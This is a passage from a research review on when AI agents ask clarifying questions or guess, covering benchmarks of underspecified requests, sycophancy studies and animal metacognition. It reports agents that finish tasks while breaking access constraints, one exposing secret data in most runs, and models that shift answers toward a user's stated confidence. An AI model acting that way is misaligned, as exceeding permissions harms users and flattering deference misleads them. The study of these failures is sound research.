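Puzzle instructions are short, and an agent in ordinary use usually has more information. For LHAW, Pu and colleagues started with complete tasks from three existing benchmarks covering office work, code repair and the use of online tools. A language model found details that could be removed and rewrote each request without them, under instructions to keep it natural. One rewritten payroll request omitted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. It still named the two input files, the output file and its columns, so a reader might not notice the omission.

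The final benchmark has 285 such requests. The researchers gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, which answered from the original request.

With the tool, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs on the online-tool tasks, 87% on the office tasks and 81% on code repair. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50%, 32% and 0%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on office tasks and 11% on code repair. Asking often helped. On average, models solved 96% of the online-tool tasks at least once in three tries when requests were complete, 44% when parts of the requests were removed, and 73% when parts were removed but agents could ask. On code repair, where most models seldom asked, the shares were 91%, 73% and 79%.

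These rates probably overstate how readily the agents notice gaps. Their instructions said that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it, so an agent could ask without having found a particular gap. GPT-5.2 also often asked when it didn't need to. In a comparison of prompting methods on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 with the standard method asked in 74% of runs where the missing detail was essential and in 58% of runs where agents could reliably do without it. With a method that made it write a plan first, it asked more often when the detail was unnecessary (88%) than when it was essential (77%). Pu and colleagues don't report how often the agents asked on the original, complete tasks.

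Vague phrases misled agents more than deletions did. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, the success rate was 29.6% after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. Vaguer wording made models more careful in the puzzle study, but the phrases there were different. "Place the next piece" gives no description at all, while "the file" sounds as if the speaker has a particular file in mind. An agent that finds a file can assume it is the intended one, much as the Workers settled on one of several spirals.

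In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. They used GPT-4o to make three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems. One version left out the goal, another left out technical requirements, and the third replaced a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". Software engineers reviewed these versions and discarded or rewrote about 12%. GPT-4o, tested on its own, solved 89% of the clarified problems but only about 9% of the unclear ones. It did worst, at 6.7%, on the problems with loose terms, which are the most likely to look complete. Li and colleagues also tested eleven coding agents and concluded that the agents notice missing information more readily than vague terms.

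They also measured what the agents asked about in their first reply. The questions covered 77% to 87% of the main points of intent that reviewers had listed for each problem, but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical requirements. Because the prompt encouraged the agents to ask, the study measures the quality of their questions more than their judgement about when to ask. The main results also contain no false-alarm rate, since all the test problems were unclear.

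### Missing goals and missing constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about which gaps in a request lead assistants to ask questions. It uses six unclear versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a shared directory. In each version, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary" instead of a line count, while the missing version named the input file but no result to produce.

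The researchers ran five models from 2026 with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tool use. With three attempts per combination, they made 20,160 runs. They counted a run as complete if it produced the required result, compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the original task, and successful if it did both. The percentages below are averages over all 20 model-harness combinations.

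| What was unclear | Asked a question | Completed the task | Complied with constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

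With the complete versions, agents finished 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. Agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. The difference was larger for some systems, such as GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, which asked in 41.0% of runs with a missing goal and 7.6% with an ambiguous one. A missing goal is an obvious gap in the request, while an ambiguous one still gives the agent something to start working on.

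Missing constraints led to the fewest questions and the most broken rules. Agents finished these tasks slightly more often than the complete versions, but every run that finished broke at least one constraint. GLM-5.3 in Codex completed the task but exposed secret or internal data in 84% of the runs. A missing goal can stop an agent because it doesn't know what to produce, but an agent can still take every step it needs when an access rule is missing. Many of the questions in this benchmark may therefore come from agents that were stuck, rather than from agents that noticed the user could have wanted several different things.

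When a constraint is missing, failing to ask about it doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because an agent can't be expected to ask about a restriction it has no sign of. The condition with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because some hint of the restriction remains. In one scheduling task, the request forbade access to clearly secret material, but the tools for reading profile data were described as resources for the submission. Agents asked in only 5.8% of the runs with ambiguous constraints and broke the rules in more than half.

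The two agent benchmarks use "constraint" to mean different things. In the study by Pu and colleagues, constraints are mostly details that shape the result, such as a spending limit or the number of decimal places. On their online-tool tasks, being able to ask raised the success rate for requests with missing constraints by 29 to 45 points, depending on the model. On code repair, it raised GPT-5.2's score by 26 points and lowered the other three models' scores by 6 to 8, a drop that may be due to chance. So models can recover this kind of constraint when a reminder prompts them to ask. The evidence that models stay silent about constraints is strongest for permissions, which an agent can ignore and still finish the job.

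Questions received no reply in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, and from zero to 3.2% with a missing constraint. The second gain is small because few runs with a missing constraint contained a question, though about 65% of those that did would have succeeded. The estimate generously assumes that one question gets the user to supply everything that was missing.

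False alarm rates are harder to determine here. NullClaw, the harness that asked most, asked on the complete tasks at a rate 6.3 points above the average of the other three, so it asked in at least 6.3% of runs with nothing missing. It asked in 12.5% of runs with missing constraints, so at least half of that rate may reflect a general readiness to ask rather than a response to what was missing.

The harness can affect whether a model asks a question more than the gap in the task does. On the same tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of the unclear runs with the NullClaw harness but in only 3.0% with OpenClaw. A harness determines what a model sees of a task and how it calls its tools, so it may change the model's uncertainty as well as its threshold for asking. Experiments on what causes a model to ask would have to keep the harness fixed.

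### When guessing is reasonable

A low ask rate isn't necessarily a fault, because guessing can be better when a mistake is easy to undo. In the benchmark by Pu and colleagues, one request gave a colour code for a spreadsheet's header cells, and an altered version gave only "a specific shade of blue". An agent that picks its own blue will fail the check, but the user could correct the colour in seconds.

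Guessing also works when the missing detail has an obvious default. On the code-repair tasks where agents reliably filled in that detail, the four models solved 89% to 100% of them without asking, so a question would only have taken up the user's time.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions when told how disruptive a question would be. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each. It asked 266 questions when the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Having a tool for asking questions raised the agent's average score by 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 with the executive. The agent also asked less often when the missing detail was harmless, so it was responding to the need for a question, to some extent,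 as well as to the user's stated availability.

The benchmarks measure the harm from a wrong guess less well. Li and colleagues record whether code passes its tests, and Pu and colleagues record how much of a task the agent completes. A wrong shade of blue and a wrong payroll total can both fail a check, although the second may leave people underpaid. Pu and colleagues calculate the improvement per question but leave accounting for the user's time to future work. Huang and colleagues' compliance score comes closest to measuring harm because it shows separately when a guess broke a rule. However, it counts all violations alike, whether the agent read internal metadata or exposed a password. None of the benchmarks measures how much harm a wrong guess does, so they can show that an agent guessed wrongly but not whether it should have asked.

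Guessing is hardest to justify when permissions are unclear. If an agent reveals a secret or opens a file it was not allowed to read, nobody can fully undo that, so even a small chance of doing so can justify asking first. Yet the agents asked about permissions less than about any other kind of gap.

A mistake is also easy to undo only if somebody notices it. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people would notice by showing 210 participants recorded turns from the puzzle and asking what they would do next as the Helper. When participants had the Worker's ordinary messages but couldn't see its board, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. When the Worker's message also described the piece it had placed, they accepted 57% of the wrong placements. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong turns,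 the figure fell to 36%, close to the 30% among people who could see the board.

The researchers could add those expressions of doubt where they were needed because they knew which turns were wrong. When they instead added doubt wherever GPT-4.1's stated uncertainty was high, people still accepted 50% of the wrong placements and only 60% of the correct ones. People accepted 49% of the correct placements that carried an expression of doubt, compared with 87% of those that didn't.

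The participants judged recordings with nothing at stake, and only 36% of the placements they saw were correct, so people in a live task might check more or less carefully. The results still matter for yielding, because a message that only repeats a person's own words gives that person little chance to spot an error.

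## Confident people with unclear goals, hesitant people with clear ones

Uncertainty-driven and cue-driven deference differ only for confident users with unclear requests and hesitant users with clear ones. Both kinds of user exist because people often need help without showing it and often hesitate for reasons unrelated to what they want.

### How well outward signs track need

San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, filmed 20 people as each built a 32-piece figure with a robot arm that fetched some of the parts. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box so that everyone would get stuck. A participant who wanted help could say "need help" and speak to a person in another room, who couldn't see them.

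Two researchers then labelled the video, separating time when the participant worked smoothly from three levels of need: pausing or looking around, trying to solve the problem (often by glancing between the figure and the instructions), and asking for help aloud. On average, people showed one of these signs for 28% of the task. Pausing and looking around took up 19.5% of the time and asking only 3.6%. After realizing they needed help, people took 2.1 minutes on average to ask for it. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked.

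An assistant that waited for a request would therefore have left people stuck for minutes, while one that stepped in at every pause would have interrupted them constantly. The 20 participants made only 27 requests in total, so they probably got through many of their pauses alone. We can't tell how many from the study, because the researchers inferred need from the signs themselves.

These people also hesitated although their goal was clear. The tablet in front of them showed what to build, but they lacked a piece, so asking what they were trying to make would have been useless. An assistant trained with such people could correctly learn that a pause means trouble and still ask the wrong kind of question.

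*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people express doubt, notes that speakers also hedge out of politeness, especially to someone of higher status such as a manager, and sound more certain than usual when they want to persuade. A polite person might say "I think it might be the old folder" while knowing exactly which folder they mean. Users may be less polite to software than to a manager, but they probably still hedge sometimes out of habit.

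The opposite case, an unclear request with no sign of doubt, is easy to find in recorded conversations. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 typed dialogues from a Minecraft building task. An Architect, who could see the target structure, gave instructions to a Builder, who placed the blocks. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 40 places where a word such as "that" could refer to two or more things, but the researchers found only one case in which an ambiguous reference to something said earlier was close to the subject of a later clarification question.

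Many of the ambiguities were harmless, as when an Architect wrote "that's perfect" without saying what was perfect. Others led to mistakes. In one dialogue the Architect referred to "the previous one", the Builder guessed wrong, and the Architect had to write back "not the one you just placed". The Architect knew which block they meant and so had no reason to sound unsure. Confident people can give unclear instructions because they are so certain of what they mean that they don't notice the words could mean something else.

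Builders did ask questions, but mostly about the task as a whole, such as "both sides or just this one?" When the researchers put language models in the Builder's place, the models asked more about ambiguous references and less about the task. For example, a model responded to "the previous one" by offering the two possible readings and asking which was right. Training a model to imitate human Builders could remove that useful behavior.

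### Writing the two voices

As before, the file listing and the written ticket can set how clear the goal is, so an experimenter only has to change the user's manner. The invented examples below show how easily changing the user's manner can change other things too.

| Request | Voice | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old project folder. | Neutral | Nothing |
| Delete the old project folder. I'm quite sure. | Confident | Nothing about which folder |
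| Um, delete the old, uh, the old project folder. | Hesitant | Nothing about which folder |
| Maybe delete the old project folder? | Hesitant | The user may not want to delete anything |
| Delete the old project folder, the early version, I think. | Hesitant | The request now points to one folder |
| Delete the old project folder, no need to check with me. | Confident | The user has told the agent not to ask |

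The fifth request has a known pitfall. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines tests in which a user challenges a model's answer, and separates challenges that only express doubt from those that also name another answer. A model may change its answer because of the doubt or the named alternative. The paper also notes that some tests create their stronger challenges by adding text to the weakest one, so any flaw in the weakest is repeated in the others. Writing each voice directly from the neutral request avoids this.

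Hedging words are not reliable on their own either. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies such as "um", which are events an observer can count. It notes that "may" and "I think" work as hedges only in some contexts. For example, "I think" is not a hedge in "the folder I think of as the old one". The paper also warns that automatic transcripts can miscount fillers, so a test of a spoken assistant would need to check which pauses and fillers reach the model.

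After writing the voices, the experimenter should check that they carry the same information about the goal. Suppose 200 people read the hesitant version and 200 the neutral one, and each picks the folder they think the user means. Samples of that size can detect a shift of about 10 percentage points. A smaller shift would go unnoticed but do little harm. If an "um" moved readers from 50% to 60% for one folder, that folder would become 1.5 times as likely as the other. With the folder payoffs used earlier, deleting without asking would be justified only if the voice made one of two evenly matched folders more than 39 times as likely as the other.

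Voice can affect more than the choice of folder, so the readers should also say whether the user wants anything deleted at all and whether the user would answer a question correctly.

A last check is whether the simulated users sound as intended. Botas and colleagues had two language models write prompts for sceptical, neutral and credulous users, then had the same models rate how strongly each prompt supported the claim. The average ratings were 0.19 for sceptical users, 0.46 for neutral users and 0.78 for credulous users. On a sample of prompts, the ratings correlated well with people's (0.83), so the prompts probably conveyed the intended attitudes. Detailed characters are harder to convey. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 characters, and a judge model rated only about 15% of the traits in their profiles as clearly expressed in the writing.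 They also cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier, politer and more complete in their first message. Simulated hesitant users may therefore make clearer requests than real ones.

### Plain questions with several answers

Short factual questions come close to the first condition, since they usually contain no hedge even when they are ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. For *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and gave them to ten models released between 2023 and 2025. In one setting, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they answered it, and a separate model recorded whether the reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows five of the models.

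| Model | Judged ambiguous, ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous, clear questions | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

When asked, most models identified most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but they almost never raised the ambiguity themselves. Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect ambiguity that they don't mention. GPT-4o's results weaken that conclusion, because it also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. Its judgements contain some information about ambiguity, but much less than its 80% rate on ambiguous questions suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, and it did so slightly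 more often when the question was clear.

The models failed to ask partly because the prompt told them to answer. But even in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, where asking was a normal part of the game, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns with image boards and 1.6% with text boards. The models are also old, and newer agents asked far more often in Pu and colleagues' benchmark, which gave them a tool for asking and told them that information might be missing.

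Su and Cardie then added Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models, which had rarely asked for clarification, did so even less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judgement setting, eight of the ten models became more likely to call clear questions clear, while six became less likely to recognize ambiguous ones. The researchers suggest that the passages acted mainly as a cue that the question was answerable. If so, something other than the user's voice was changing the models' judgements without making the goal any clearer.

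Their figures partly support this reading. With the passages, GPT-4o called 62% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones ambiguous. It was more likely than before to call either kind of question clear, as the cue explanation predicts, but the gap between the two kinds also widened from 18 points to 27, so the passages also helped it tell them apart somewhat. A set of passages may also cover only one of the possible answers, which gives a model that relies on them less reason to see an ambiguity. Separating these explanations would require two versions of the passages that look equally helpful, one of which mentions both answers.

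### Users who want to check first

*PersonaCUABench* comes closer to ordinary use because its agents act for users who phrase the same task in different ways. Li and colleagues used 74 tasks. Half were searches for information on live websites, and half were actions, such as booking or sending something, on copies of real sites. A language model playing one of 44 characters rewrote each task in that character's words and answered the agent's questions. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted every task for four characters and once with the original instruction.

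On the action tasks, agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% of those where the user told them to act. This is the largest difference in asking between kinds of user in any of these studies, but it is weak evidence about hesitation, because a user who writes "show me the offer before you send it" may be completely sure what they want. That user has given an instruction about who decides, and an agent should follow it even if the agent is certain of the goal. Most of the questions in those runs were requests for confirmation, which are closer to yielding than to asking about an unclear goal.

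The result shows that a test of hesitation must exclude explicit instructions about whether to check in. Real users who sound unsure may often ask to look before the agent acts. If the test's hesitant prompts include that request, an agent that waits could be obeying the request rather than reacting to the tone. The same problem arises if the confident prompts include "just do it" and the agent goes ahead.

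In the simulation, the users who asked for control were also generally not the ones who left out requirements. Li and colleagues looked at runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original instruction. Requirements the user never mentioned were the main cause in 22.9% of these runs for the older characters and 6.2% for the experts. Stops the user had asked for were the main cause in 20.2% for the experts and 3.5% for the young characters. An agent that asked mainly when users wanted control would have put many of its questions to the people whose requests were most complete. The characters are based on assumptions about age, education and income, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about real groups from them.

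Across all nine models, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Asking about a stated requirement can be proper when the user wants to confirm a step, so the 53% is not an error rate. The low share of questions about missing details is more informative, because users left out many details on the information tasks and the agents rarely asked about them. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of those runs.

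The gaps also had little effect on GPT-6 Astra in the information tasks. It asked in 21.1% of runs with the original instructions, which stated the task in full, and 23.0% with the characters' incomplete requests. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 7.9% and 11.8%, respectively. On the action tasks, where many characters wanted to review the work, the rates rose much more, from 25.0% to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 27.8% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The simplest explanation is that these agents respond more to what users say about control than to what users leave out, although the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

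### How a user's certainty affects agreement

Researchers have studied the effect of a user's confidence most closely in work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. These experiments keep the content of a question the same and vary how strongly the user seems to believe something, which is nearly the manipulation needed here.

Bhalla and Gligorić ran six models on 500 prompts from each of three collections: moral judgements of personal conflicts, comparisons of two written answers, and debate questions. They added a nudge toward or away from one response, expressed at one of three levels of certainty. The models mostly sided with the user, and more so when the user sounded surer, though the form of the sentence mattered too. In the comparison task, when the nudge was a command, Llama 4 Scout chose the first answer about twice as often when pushed weakly toward it as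 when pushed weakly away, and about 68 times as often when the pushes were strong. When the nudge was a question, the user's certainty made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted against firm users on the debate questions.

Dubois and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in experiments that Bhalla and Gligorić and Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, both summarize. Models sided with the user least after a question, more after a statement, and most after a statement of conviction.

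Botas and colleagues express the effect as a slope. A score of 20 means that the belief expressed in the model's reply moves a fifth as far, in log-odds, as the user's apparent belief. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim, the range was 17 to 70. Suppose a model would put a claim at 50% for a neutral user. A user who sounded 90% sure would move it to about 60% at a score of 19, Claude Fable 5's result on tasks, and to about 82% at a score of 70. Folder requests are tasks too, so the higher task scores may be more relevant.

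Parikh's study of 106 models complicates the pattern. He gave each model 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as what to call a cat, and required a yes or a no. The user either asked a neutral question or stated a preference followed by "right?" or "maybe?". The table gives the average share of replies that agreed, for three wordings of the question.

| Wording of the question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
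|---|---|---|---|
| Names one option ("Is Luna the better choice?") | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Names both options first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed with the tentative user 21 to 30 points more than with the confident one, and nearly all of them agreed more with the tentative user under every wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both "right?" and "I've settled on" express confidence in Luna, but they had opposite effects. Parikh concludes that the models that resisted "right?" were responding to the form of the request, not to what it implies about the user. An experiment that tested only one confident phrase could therefore find either effect.

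The word "maybe" may also change the question. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Could Luna be better?", and a model could truthfully say yes to that for both names. The third wording is harder to read this way, and its gap was the smallest, at 21 points. For the same reason, "maybe" would be a poor choice for the hesitant folder request.

Parikh also traced the gap through four openly published training pipelines. None of the base models, which have only learned to predict text, responded measurably differently to the two phrases. After post-training, which turns them into assistants, all four did, by 10 to 28 points. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that training can make an assistant sensitive to how sure a user sounds. It doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible, and none of the four assistants showed the resistance to "right?" found in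 recent commercial models.

### From agreement about facts to deference about goals

A user's confidence is better evidence about their own goal than about outside facts. If a user says firmly that they mean the finished project's folder, an agent should believe them, because the user decides which folder they mean. A well-informed model should barely change its view of a historical claim because the user sounds sure, since their confidence has no effect on whether the claim is true. The responsiveness that counts as a fault in research on sycophancy can therefore be correct when the user is stating a goal. An agent would still be wrong to treat a firm tone as an answer when the user hasn't made clear which folder they mean.

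The direction of the effect doesn't carry over either. If models go along with firm users, they may, like a cue-driven assistant, skip the question that a confident user's unclear request needs. If they go along with tentative users, as with "maybe?", they may accept a hesitant person's suggestion without asking, unlike a cue-driven assistant. These experiments can't settle the matter because they gave the models little or no room to ask. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only one-word answers, Parikh allowed only yes or no, and Botas and colleagues accepted free replies but scored only support for a claim.

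Two findings do carry over. A phrase with almost no bearing on the answer can change a model's behaviour by 20 points or more, and the effect depends on the exact wording. A test of deference should therefore use several phrases for each voice and report the results for each phrase before averaging.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that whether a model changes its answer depends on both how hard the user pushes and how firmly the model held the answer beforehand. For multiple-choice questions, they measured firmness as the model's lead, in log-probability, for its own answer over the one the user suggests. They measured the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a model that flips less often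 may simply have started with larger leads. To account for this, they sorted the questions into five groups by initial lead and compared suggestions within each group.

Plotting an assistant's ask rate against its belief, with a separate curve for each voice, takes the same precaution for questions.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the user only objected to an answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version abandoned it more often than its base did, at every level of firmness. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Models that weighed the objection as evidence would have given up loosely held answers more readily. This resembles a failure of screening off, since the cue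 had nearly as much effect even when the model had good reason to be sure. However, these models are much weaker than current assistants, and they only answered questions rather than taking actions.

### The hesitant user with a clear request

None of these studies measures how often agents ask questions when a request is fully specified but hesitantly worded. *PersonaCUABench* has the neutral version, because its original instructions state the whole task. On the action tasks, the share of runs in which agents still asked something ranged from zero for Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 27.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Hesitant wording would have to raise the rate above that baseline to count as having an effect.

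The same benchmark shows that a needless question can make a task fail, as well as interrupt the user. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, its completion rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of the 36 tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success, so chance could account for part of the drop. In all five new failures, the simulated user answered with a condition that was not in the task, such as a year for which the site had no data, and the agent followed it.

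Real users can also improvise when an assistant asks about something they hadn't considered. Someone who writes a complete request but hesitates out of politeness could end up asking for a detail they never cared about. The earlier folder calculation deducts only 1 for a needless question, which would be too little for that user. The language model that played the users exaggerates the problem, since 78% of its answers to all the agents' questions added details that weren't in the task. Nobody knows how often people would do the same.

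*PersonaCUABench* could supply the missing condition with a small change. Its characters alter both the manner and the content of a request. A version that altered only the manner would make the user sound unsure but keep the original instruction complete. Running the 36 action tasks once in each voice would leave a margin of error of about 20 points on the difference in how often the assistant asks. Ten runs of each task would reduce that to about 6, small enough to detect an effect the size of those Parikh found for a single word.

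## Whether an agent's own uncertainty causes it to hold back

If an assistant asks more questions when its measured uncertainty is high, the uncertainty may not be the cause, because a request that looks difficult could raise both. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades about the same problem in experiments on animals that decline hard tests, and researchers now use similar methods on language models.

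### Animals that decline hard tests

In the standard experiment, an animal can take or skip a test of memory or perception. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a version by Robert Hampton in which macaques saw a picture and had to find its match after a delay. On some trials they could skip the test and get a less preferred food. The monkeys matched less accurately after long delays, and those were the tests they skipped. When they could choose whether to take a test, they stayed accurate even after long delays.

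The monkeys may have skipped tests because they noticed that they had forgotten the picture. Or they may have learned that skipping after a long wait brings more food, whatever they remember. In that case, they resemble a cue-driven assistant, responding to the length of the delay as the assistant responds to the user's "um".

Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that simple mechanisms like this were enough to explain the data from existing methods. (Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.) Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), on the other side of the debate, had already accepted part of the criticism in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*. They noted that many studies had directly rewarded the "uncertain" response, which makes it easier to explain as a learned habit. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) replied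 that learned associations explained some of the field's important results poorly.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews controls for the possibility that monkeys skip trials because they have learned which images to skip, not because they are uncertain. One control is to change both the images and the task, so that what a monkey learned about the old images no longer helps. Rhesus monkeys have still used the skip response in new tasks, and they also tended to skip when the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember.

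Another control delays the feedback. In one version, monkeys completed a block of trials before receiving all their rewards, followed by all their penalty timeouts, so the order of the feedback didn't match the order of their answers. This made it much harder for them to learn which images led to failure. Monkeys that still skip the hard trials are probably not relying on a reward history for each image.

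Neither control rules out response competition. An animal that remembers nothing feels little pull toward any of the answers, so it may press the skip button by default. To test for this, researchers can offer the choice to skip before the test appears, when there are no answers to compete with it, or let the animal bet on its answer afterwards. Rhesus monkeys have succeeded in both versions. Orangutans and gorillas did less well when they had to choose beforehand, and only one animal in each of two experiments avoided the trials it should have.

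In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the brain disrupted a monkey's memory, but the monkey still skipped trials appropriately. Nothing on the screen could have indicated that its memory was worse, so this is strong evidence that it was not relying on outside cues, though the result comes from a single animal.

According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own mental processes, but the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. Some doubt remains about what the agreement covers. Beran (2019) still saw important empirical and theoretical challenges ten years after the 2009 exchange. *Knowing Ourselves Together* notes that disabling parts of the prefrontal cortex can change how well animals judge their own performance without changing the performance itself. That suggests a separate process of self-assessment,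 but the paper adds that it could be automatic and learned from reward.

This remaining dispute matters less for assistants, because uncertainty-driven deference doesn't require the agent to be aware of being uncertain.

### An animal's own hesitation

Animals also hesitate visibly. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult*, trained three chimpanzees to touch pictures on a screen in a fixed order, then showed them two pictures at a time. All three moved a hand back and forth between the pictures more often when the choice was harder, although they seldom chose wrongly. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a dolphin classified tones as high or low and could escape a difficult trial. The dolphin wavered most over the ambiguous tones, and often wavered just before escaping.

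The wavering makes the escape harder to interpret, because the dolphin may have escaped out of uncertainty or may have learned to press the escape paddle whenever it wavered. Hampton (2009), in *Focusing the uncertainty*, distinguishes metacognition based on stimuli that anyone can observe from metacognition based on private mental states. Wavering is observable, although the animal also feels its own movement. Allritz and colleagues note that responding to one's own wavering may be no more than a learned chain of actions, but that people also use such signals to judge their own confidence, so it may be unfair to exclude them for animals.

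One way to tell cue-driven from uncertainty-driven behavior is to check whether the animal uses the visible cue at all. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, macaques wagered on their own answers, and their wagers normally didn't depend on how fast they had answered. The monkeys began to rely on their reaction times only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex.

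A language model's equivalent of wavering is writing something like "it could be either folder" in its reasoning. If that text leads the model to ask a question, its deference still depends on its own uncertainty, provided the text reflects how many folders it thinks the user could mean. A user's "um" is different because it comes from someone else. But a model might copy a hesitant user's phrasing and start hedging in its own reasoning, which would blur the distinction, so experimenters should check whether the model's reasoning becomes more hesitant when only the user's tone changes.

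### Handing a question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out test for language models. In its delegate game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Before the game starts, the prompt shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate answered each correctly. The questions came from two collections, one of scientific reasoning and one of obscure facts, each with multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

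The game discourages models from relying on how hard a question looks. A model that reports its confidence can copy what a person would say about such a question, but in the game it only chooses who answers. The teammate's record also gives the model a new standard of difficulty, which may differ from the one it learned in training.

Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions alone. For models whose probabilities were available, he measured uncertainty as the entropy over the multiple-choice options. He then had to control for surface signs of difficulty, including the question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right.

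A partial correlation measures how closely a model's delegation decisions follow its uncertainty, measured as entropy, after accounting for surface signs such as question length. It is computed by predicting both the decisions and the entropy from the surface signs, then correlating what remains of each. If a model delegates long questions and is also uncertain about them, this removes the part of the link that length explains. A value of 0 means that the model's uncertainty doesn't help predict its decisions beyond what the surface signs already predict, and a value of 1 means that the remainders match perfectly.

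Most of the models with available probabilities showed a significant link between entropy and delegation. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means entropy accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the surface signs left unexplained. When Ackerman replaced entropy with whether the model had answered correctly on its own, the highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Newer models generally did better, but the newest in the study date from August 2025.

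The surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' uncertainty did. They also misled the models, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were better at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. A folder agent could similarly ask about requests that only resemble difficult ones.

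Asking the models how confident they were worked worse. Their stated confidence depended more on surface cues than their decisions in the game did, and it was usually less closely linked to entropy. A user's hesitant tone might therefore distort a model's stated confidence, much as it could distort answer probabilities.

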